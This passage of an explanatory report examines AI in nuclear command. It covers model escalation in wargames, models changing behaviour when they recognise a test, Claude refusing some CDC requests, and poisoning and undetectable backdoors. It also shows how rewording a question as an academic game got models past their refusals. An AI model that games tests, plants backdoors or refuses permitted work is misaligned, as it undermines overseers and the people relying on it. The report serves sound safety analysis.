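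Jensen and colleagues also measured how often the models gave the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four matched on 67%. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would match on about 44% of prompts, close to the real figure, but at least four would match on 84%, well above the real figure. Consistency must therefore have varied between prompts, with the models nearly always giving the same answer on some and answering almost at random on others.

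An officer who asks a model a question once cannot tell whether it would give the same answer again. Asking many times would show how much the answers vary, and so would shuffling the options, as Jensen and colleagues did on every run. Engineers can also remove most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, but the model would then only repeat one of its possible answers. This would not prevent changes in wording from affecting the answer. Shrivastava and colleagues found that such changes altered models' decisions when they tested them in simulated military crises in 2024. A consistent answer is also not necessarily a good one, and Jensen and colleagues supplied no correct answers for comparison because experts do not have any.

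The models' recommendations also varied with the state they were advising. Seven of the eight recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect a sound judgement about a weak state with few alternatives, or it may reflect common assumptions about North Korea in the training text. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

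Whether a model refuses to discuss a nuclear strike can depend on how the question is worded. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game between two invented countries competing for a resource called "oranium". Only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game with no risk of retaliation. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played once the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, the language of the prompt also mattered, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A developer's assurance that a model refuses to discuss nuclear strikes is therefore weak evidence until testers have tried other wordings.

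These experiments also differ from the work a staff would want a model to do. A model playing a leader has to act, often in a game that penalizes delay, whereas an adviser can set out several options, ask for more information or say that the evidence is too thin. Jensen and colleagues come closer to advice by asking for a recommendation, but they write that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce real use. None of the experiments measured what an officer would do after reading the model's answer. Even a rare bad recommendation could matter, because people tend to over-trust such advice.

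### The case for using models in wargames

Payne is more hopeful than the headlines suggest. He writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he values them for studying crises. Models could play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with people, and staffs could use them to look for weak points in a deterrence arrangement or an alliance commitment. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks commentary sceptical of the alarm, calls Payne's paper thoughtful and more careful than most of the reporting on it.

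Inconsistent answers matter less when a staff officer asks a language model what an adversary might do than when the officer asks for the best response to an attack, which requires one reliable answer. The officer can learn from a wide range of possible adversary moves, and even an implausible one may expose a gap in a plan.

The difficulty is what Payne calls calibration, or establishing where the models' reasoning resembles that of people and where it doesn't. In his games, each model predicted its opponent's next move, so its forecasts could be checked quickly, which is seldom possible in real crises. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. The 50-point margin is generous at the lower end of the scale, where a forecast of border incursions would fall within it even if the opponent withdrew all its forces or launched an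 all-out conventional war.

The forecasts were also poor when they mattered most. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down and predicted a conventional offensive on the same turn that GPT-5.2 launched its nuclear strikes. Because the opponents were other language models, even a high score would be weak evidence that a model could predict the Russian or Chinese leadership.

### When a model recognises a test

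All of this evidence comes from games, and a model may behave differently in a real crisis. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the tester wants, so tests can overstate or understate how often it would misbehave in real use.

Surprisingly, tests can make models look worse than they are. OpenAI studied how often models respected warnings, and found that those prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) did so more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained somewhat useful for comparing models.

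A contest over "oranium" is easy to recognise as fiction. A model might launch nuclear weapons because nothing is at stake in a game, but be more careful when real lives are at risk. It might also hold back because the scenario resembles a safety test, then behave differently when the intelligence reports look genuine. It is therefore unclear whether the published rates of nuclear use are too high or too low.

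OpenAI could measure the gap because it had records of ordinary use to compare with its tests, but nobody has such records for nuclear crises. Staffs could make a wargame harder to recognise by using real report formats and archived sensor data. But OpenAI finds that more capable models are better at spotting artificial details, so newer models may recognise a scenario that seemed realistic to older ones. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the model before it.

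In November 1979, officers briefly had to treat a simulated attack as real. A model that has seen many simulated attacks in testing might make the opposite mistake and take a real attack for another exercise.

### How far outsiders can check a developer

A government that cannot answer these questions by testing might rely on the developer's assurances. Two reviews by METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, show how far an outsider can confirm such assurances, though neither review concerned nuclear uses.

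Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. That reason weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers gave less weight to the company's training and safeguards. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

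Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation and says the problem may be more widespread than the company believes.

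Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This better access allowed the reviewers to question a specific judgement as well as the general argument.

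But access to a model cannot make up for a lack of methods for testing it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of "auditing" such claims, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that a developer's training may simply have taught a model to do well on the published tests. A defence ministry that depended on a commercial developer could demand more access than METR had in October, including to training records and earlier versions of the model. It would still have to decide what evidence is enough for a nuclear staff, and no public standard specifies this.

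## How operators respond to machine advice

Governments often answer doubts about AI in nuclear command by promising to keep a human in the loop. An officer would read the machine's output and then decide, so the result would depend on both. Testers cannot tell how often the two together will be right by measuring only the machine's accuracy, so they also have to test officers using the machine under the time pressure of a crisis.

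### Two opposite errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead an officer to act on a false alarm, or to fail to respond to a real attack that the machine missed. Operators may also reject good advice from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion, or under-trust.

A more accurate machine can make the final decisions worse if people check it less. Suppose officers use two machines on 1,000 cases each. The first gives wrong advice in 100 cases, but the officers know its faults and miss only 20 of these errors. The second gives wrong advice in only 50, but the officers have come to rely on it and miss 40.

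| Outcome in 1,000 cases | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 880 | 940 |
| Right advice, rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Errors by the machine | 100 | 50 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 40 | 50 |

The second machine makes half as many errors as the first, but the final decisions made with it contain more errors. They contain exactly as many as the machine would have made alone, so the officers' checking doesn't reduce the total number of errors. Halving a machine's error rate reduces the number of wrong answers that people accept only if they become less than twice as likely to accept each one. Here that likelihood rises from 20% to 80%.

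These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same tendency. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator studies in which people with very good but imperfect automation made more mistakes. They missed problems that the system did not point out, and followed it even when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

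People can also be too quick to stop trusting a machine. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and they lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in humans when it made a mistake. Warning officers would have a better reason for distrust, because most of their alarms might be false.

Frequent false alerts can also make people approve things without thinking. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, and one restarted the machine several times without realising it was giving a patient repeated overdoses.

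### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024). Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly obscured and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

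In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Whether the advice was right was random.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. Participants also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested, and less often if they had done well while practicing.

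The advice was often right, so participants who changed their answers were not necessarily showing automation bias. They averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. Few participants were at the top of the knowledge scale, as only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared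 with 9.0% for the comparison group. The rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that under-trust was much more common than automation bias. This comparison is doubtful. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it includes 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it covered every easy round with AI advice. The AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those rounds, so the 44.4% probably includes many trials in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

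The result for wrong advice is sounder, but it does not prove that military training protects people from wrong advice. The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52% for the public, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The study adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but not for the difference in dates. It also does not show how experienced officers would judge a missile warning.

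### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can identify targets and fire at them with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. According to the US Army Research Laboratory, two of eleven Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

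The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself, but received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. A second, simpler identification method was unavailable because the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

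The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. They therefore kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode this allowed the system to fire. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

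Horowitz and colleagues wrote that people kept the final authority to fire in both cases. In the second, however, the officer gave the order that led to the launch without realising it would. Human approval gives little protection if the person approving does not know what will follow.

SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, judged that the Patriot had too much autonomy. After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot crews to fire only with its specific permission. This gave people more control, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission.

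### The USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system can also fire automatically, but the Navy has traditionally given its crews a larger role. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes used Aegis to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend.

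The evidence that this was a case of under-trust is ambiguous, although it is often used as an example. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the system's output, whereas Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say the crew did not seem to recognise the information, in which case they could not have distrusted it. If the crew misread a clear display under stress, better training might have helped, but if the display made the aircraft's climb hard to see, the Navy needed to redesign it.

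| Aircraft | Machine error | Human error | Design and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the classification | Broad criteria, missing codes and equipment, training to trust the system |
| F-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that did not exist | Ordered "ready" without realising that the system would fire | The same order could mean "prepare" or "fire", depending on the mode |
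| Iran Air 655, 1988 | None in identifying the aircraft | Reported a climbing airliner as a descending military aircraft | The part played by the displays is unclear from these accounts |

Testing the machine alone might have revealed the overly broad criteria that led to the Tornado's misidentification, but it would not have revealed the misunderstanding over "ready" or the errors on the Vincennes.

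### Why crews are hard to test

To show with 95% confidence that officers accept fewer than 1% of convincing false alarms, testers need about 300 trials in which no officer accepts one, by the same reasoning as for the machine. Few people are qualified to take part, and ten trials with one officer provide less evidence than one trial with each of ten officers. A new version of the software may make different mistakes, so testers might have to start again.

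Frequent trials also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Officers who see a false alarm every week in training learn to expect one, but on duty they might go years without a serious alarm. A busy afternoon in a simulator cannot reproduce the conditions of a real shift. The Army general who asked for Hawley's help after the shootdowns described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

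Participants in an exercise usually know it isn't real. Commanders could insert simulated alarms into ordinary shifts without warning, but the false alarm of November 1979 shows the danger of putting simulated attacks on a live system. Presidents seldom take part in nuclear exercises, and their stand-ins may respond differently to the same advice.

Some parts of the problem are easier to test. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, said that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Such a test can reveal confusing displays and orders. But Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He adds that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information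 they see, in which case they would have no reason to check it.

Test results also go out of date as people lose skills that the machine has taken over. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing, which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

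Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a similar concern about loss of skill among airline pilots. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, a situation that automation had made rare. A confusing series of alerts also contributed to the crash, so loss of skill was not the only cause.

Nuclear warning officers who relied on a learned system to interpret sensor readings every day might likewise lose the ability to check the readings themselves, as officers checked them in 1979 and 1980. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable feared that this loss of skill could lead to panic if the AI failed.

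### Training, uncertainty and a first opinion

Better training is the most obvious remedy. According to Hawley, the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its Patriot courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not make the courses much longer, and crews still changed jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar errors continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Practice with known failures therefore seems to help less when the failure is new. Hawley recommends training crews on harder and more varied cases and letting them learn from experience when to trust the system.

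Designers could also show how uncertain the machine is. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-judged trust. However, the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets could not have known this and had reason to believe the description, but the result shows that a statement of confidence can influence people even when it is unfounded.

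A stated probability helps operators only if alarms rated at 90% turn out to be real about 90% of the time. Engineers cannot check this for a nuclear warning system without real attacks, and the Soviet system gave its 1983 false alarm the highest rating.

A third remedy is for officers to record their own assessment before they see the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the best designs encourage people to think critically and verify the output independently. Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer first, and some still switched to a wrong one. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the results cannot show how much the order helps. Committing to an answer might also make people less willing to accept a correction.

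The first assessment is independent only if officers can work from data that the machine has not filtered. A command centre could have one team read the sensor data directly and another use the learned system, then compare their conclusions before passing on a warning. This would keep the first team's skills in use and might expose errors by either team. But it would require more trained officers, and if an attack left only minutes to respond, there might be no time to resolve a disagreement.

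## Securing models, data and suppliers

The false alarms of the Cold War and the Patriot shootdowns were accidents, but an enemy could try to cause similar failures on purpose. It could do so without breaking into a command centre, because a machine-learning system passes through many organisations before nuclear staff can use it, and an attacker could tamper with it at any of them.

### From source data to daily use

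A warning centre might use a language model to summarise foreign reports. The developer trains a general model on text collected from the public web, then trains it further on examples written by contractors. It relies on software and chips made by others. A contractor copies the finished weights onto a government network, where officers give the model new reports every day. Later the developer delivers a replacement, and the process starts again.

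| Step | What an adversary could change | What a defender can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Documents on websites that developers collect | The origin of each document, and any odd patterns in it | A few harmless-looking documents among millions |
| Training | The examples, the code or the random starting values | Logs, or a repeat of the training run | Changes by someone who also controls the logs |
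| Purchased components | A software library or a ready-made model | The supplier's identity, known flaws and the source code | Behaviour stored in a ready-made model's weights |
| Chips | The design, or the parts themselves in transit | Sample chips, and the same calculation on chips from different makers | A fault that appears only in rare conditions |
| Delivery | The file of weights | The developer's digital signature | Anything that went wrong before the developer signed |
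| Updates | The behaviour of the new version | Fresh tests, and comparison with the old version | Behaviour that the tests do not set off |
| Use | Sensor signals, or the text of reports | Other sensors, and the original reports | Deception that affects every source alike |

These checks work best on files, code and other things that engineers can compare with a known original. They work worst on the model's weights, because nobody can tell from reading them what the model has learned. The chip fault of June 1980, which nobody had tried to hide, suggests that hardware is also hard to check.

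The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists poisoned data, tampered code and deceptive inputs among the risks of AI in nuclear command. It recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, against both the software and the officers who use it. The memo cites no real attack of this kind on a nuclear system, and the best public evidence comes from experiments and mathematics.

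### How few documents it takes

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a system learns. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Earlier research on language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe on that assumption, because 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could plant.

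In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

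The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only about one token (a word or part of a word) in 620,000 of the largest model's training text. An attacker therefore does not seem to need more documents to poison a bigger model, and the developer has more text to search for them.

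In a smaller experiment, a trigger switched a model's output from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied with those that contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack.

These results do not show that 250 documents could corrupt a nuclear warning tool. Gibberish is simple to plant, and an officer would notice it at once. A useful attack might make a model play down reports of one country's missile movements while summarising everything else correctly, and nobody knows how many documents that would take. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Earlier findings on this are mixed, and the German backdoor weakened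 when the researchers continued training on clean text. The leading commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights.

The result matters most for language models, which train on more text than people can read. A missile classifier learns from a much smaller collection because genuine data are scarce, so analysts could examine every recording. But forged recordings could make up a larger share of a small collection.

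### Backdoors that testers cannot find

A single test can expose a backdoor if the tester knows its trigger. Otherwise the tester has to search for the trigger, and a long run of correct answers is weak evidence that no backdoor exists. The statistics used for false alarms apply to events that occur by chance, but an attacker chooses when to activate a backdoor and with what input.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search, meaning roughly one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. The proofs assume, as proofs about encryption do, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

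Their first construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a part to the classifier that checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature. Natural inputs practically never contain one, so the classifier's outputs for them are unchanged. But someone with the key can get any output they want by slightly adjusting the input. Testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one difference. An engineer who could inspect the network's internals might notice the added part.

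The second construction also defeats that engineer, but only for two simple kinds of learned system, one of them a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. The attacker uses the agreed data and follows the agreed training procedure, changing only the random numbers it starts from. No efficient inspection can then distinguish the backdoored system from a clean one, even with all of the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not prove that a backdoor can be hidden this well in the large networks now in use.

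The result also limits robustness proofs. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor while appearing to use the same method. No tool could then efficiently prove the clean classifiers robust, because it would fail on the backdoored ones and so expose them. A finished proof about one network and one region of inputs remains valid, but for some robust networks the tools will never finish in a reasonable time.

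Four years later, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reported a more encouraging result for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training to obtain a trigger detector. The model therefore cannot learn a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded or failed together.

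The defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of inputs, each labelled by whether it triggers the backdoor. A nuclear staff might have no such set, because an enemy could keep the trigger unused until the day of an attack. Kaneko's proof does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random starting values. In principle, outsiders who can only plant mislabelled data are therefore easier to defend against than someone inside the company that trains the model.

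Goldwasser and colleagues examined several remedies that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A customer could demand proof that the developer ran the training correctly, using random numbers the customer supplied. This would take much more computation than ordinary training, and it helps only if the customer already knows how the model should be trained. Training the delivered model a little further might disrupt a backdoor, but they showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can also work if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters inputs.

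### Deceiving a model from outside

An enemy who hasn't tampered with a model or planted a backdoor can still look for inputs that it gets wrong. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an ordinary classifier mislabel it. Fooling a warning satellite this way would be harder, because the enemy would have to use real heat and light, seen through the atmosphere from tens of thousands of kilometres away, instead of editing pixels in a file. Decoys and jamming are cruder but probably more practical. Radar offers an independent check unless the enemy deceives it as well.

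Text is easier to manipulate. A model that summarises foreign news processes documents that a foreign government may have written, and some of them could contain hidden instructions to the model. Checking every summary against the originals would remove much of the benefit of using the model.

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, describes a "liar's dividend" for attackers who poison data. Leaders who merely suspect that their data are false may be unable to decide, or may escalate by mistake. In the study's tabletop exercise, players had more confidence in human advice than in machine advice.

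### What isolation can and cannot stop

Armed forces keep their most sensitive networks physically separate from the internet, an arrangement called an air gap. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a malicious program that crossed an air gap to reach Iranian nuclear centrifuges in 2010. They also cite the SolarWinds attack of 2020 as an example of the risk from insecure contractors. They advise designers of nuclear command systems to "assume breach", which means planning as if an intruder were already inside.

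Isolation protects a model from remote control. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon produced an unusually detailed public account of how this works. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company delivers its Claude models to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then cannot access them, alter them, shut them down or see what officials ask them. The delivered models do not change on their own.

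But a backdoor in the weights crosses the air gap with the model, and the trigger can arrive later in the sensor data or reports the system processes. Every new version brings the same risk. Engineers cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic trains a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. A nuclear staff could refuse new versions, but it would then be left with the old model's known faults and lack of information about newer weapons. Any version it accepted would need approval again.

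### Records, signatures and second suppliers

Developers can record the provenance of a model, meaning where each dataset, software component and earlier version came from. If a source is later found to be poisoned, investigators can use the records to find which models were built from it. The records do not show which sources are poisoned, however, and a company may be unwilling to hand over records that would help its competitors.

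Signing protects a model during delivery. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the file of weights and signs it with a secret key, and the customer repeats the calculation when the file arrives. If anyone has changed a single weight in between, the fingerprints will differ. However, signing cannot reveal tampering that happened before the file was signed. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted their code before the company signed its update, so customers received a compromised program with a valid signature.

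A government could train its own models, choosing the data, the code and the random starting values. This would remove the risk from an outside developer, who is the hardest attacker to catch according to the mathematical results, but not the risk from a disloyal employee. Training in-house looks feasible for a missile classifier, but a general language model needs vast amounts of outside text, along with computing power and expertise that are concentrated in a few companies. An agency could instead take a ready-made model and train it further on secret data, but any backdoor in the original weights might survive.

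Buying models from two suppliers instead of one makes it less likely that every model is compromised, but more likely that at least one is. Suppose that each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering a compromised model, independently of the other. If an alarm requires both models to agree, the chance that an enemy can forge one falls from 5% to 0.25%, because the enemy must control both models. The chance that it can block a real alarm rises from 5% to 9.75%, because controlling either model is enough. Letting either model raise the alarm reverses the two risks. A second supplier therefore helps with "never" at the expense of "always", or the reverse. The suppliers may not be independent either, since two companies that collect the same web pages could take in the same poisoned documents.

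### When the supplier is a company

Even without sabotage, a nuclear staff can lose the use of a model. A contract may forbid a task that the staff later needs done, or the model may refuse it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to resolve the problem. Similar refusals during a nuclear crisis would fail to meet the "always" requirement.

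AI companies also retire models much faster than armed forces replace equipment, and now release several new leading models within a few years. If a model runs on the company's machines, the company can withdraw it. A government that holds its own copy can keep running it if the contract allows, but may have to do so without the developer's help.

Having few alternatives makes each of these problems worse. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Claude was one of the few AI models available for classified work in February 2026. Defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become only when they saw the risk of losing access, according to Ma (2026) in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*.

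### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied models for classified American networks since June 2024. Its terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for surveillance by AI.

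On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to label it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter in March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude directly in contracts with the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War.

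Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to delivered models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin permanently blocked that designation, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported.

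On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse legitimate military tasks. The company's motives did not matter to the majority. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

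The courts' technical findings are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Anthropic cannot access a model it has already delivered, but it decides how to train the next one. Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why the government's own testing would miss hidden biases. Goldwasser and colleagues give a theoretical reason why such testing might miss a deliberate backdoor. That reason applies to every outside developer, however, and neither court based its ruling on evidence that Anthropic had planted a backdoor.

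On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The September ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government, which was already discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

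### Whether nuclear uses were at issue

Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions mentioned nuclear weapons, but a hypothetical missile attack became one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop missiles heading for the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report, describes the example as a nuclear strike by an intercontinental missile, while Albergotti's sources spoke of hypersonic missiles. According to the officials, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

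Michael later gave a different version of the claim in a court declaration, saying that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Both accounts could be partly true if the company offered a general exemption for missile defence and case-by-case exceptions for other uses. The Republic also reported that Michael said the dispute followed a debate about AI in Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system.

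The argument was therefore about shooting down missiles, not about warning the President or launching a nuclear strike. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that a human remained in the loop for all decisions on using nuclear weapons, and that no policy to change this was being considered.

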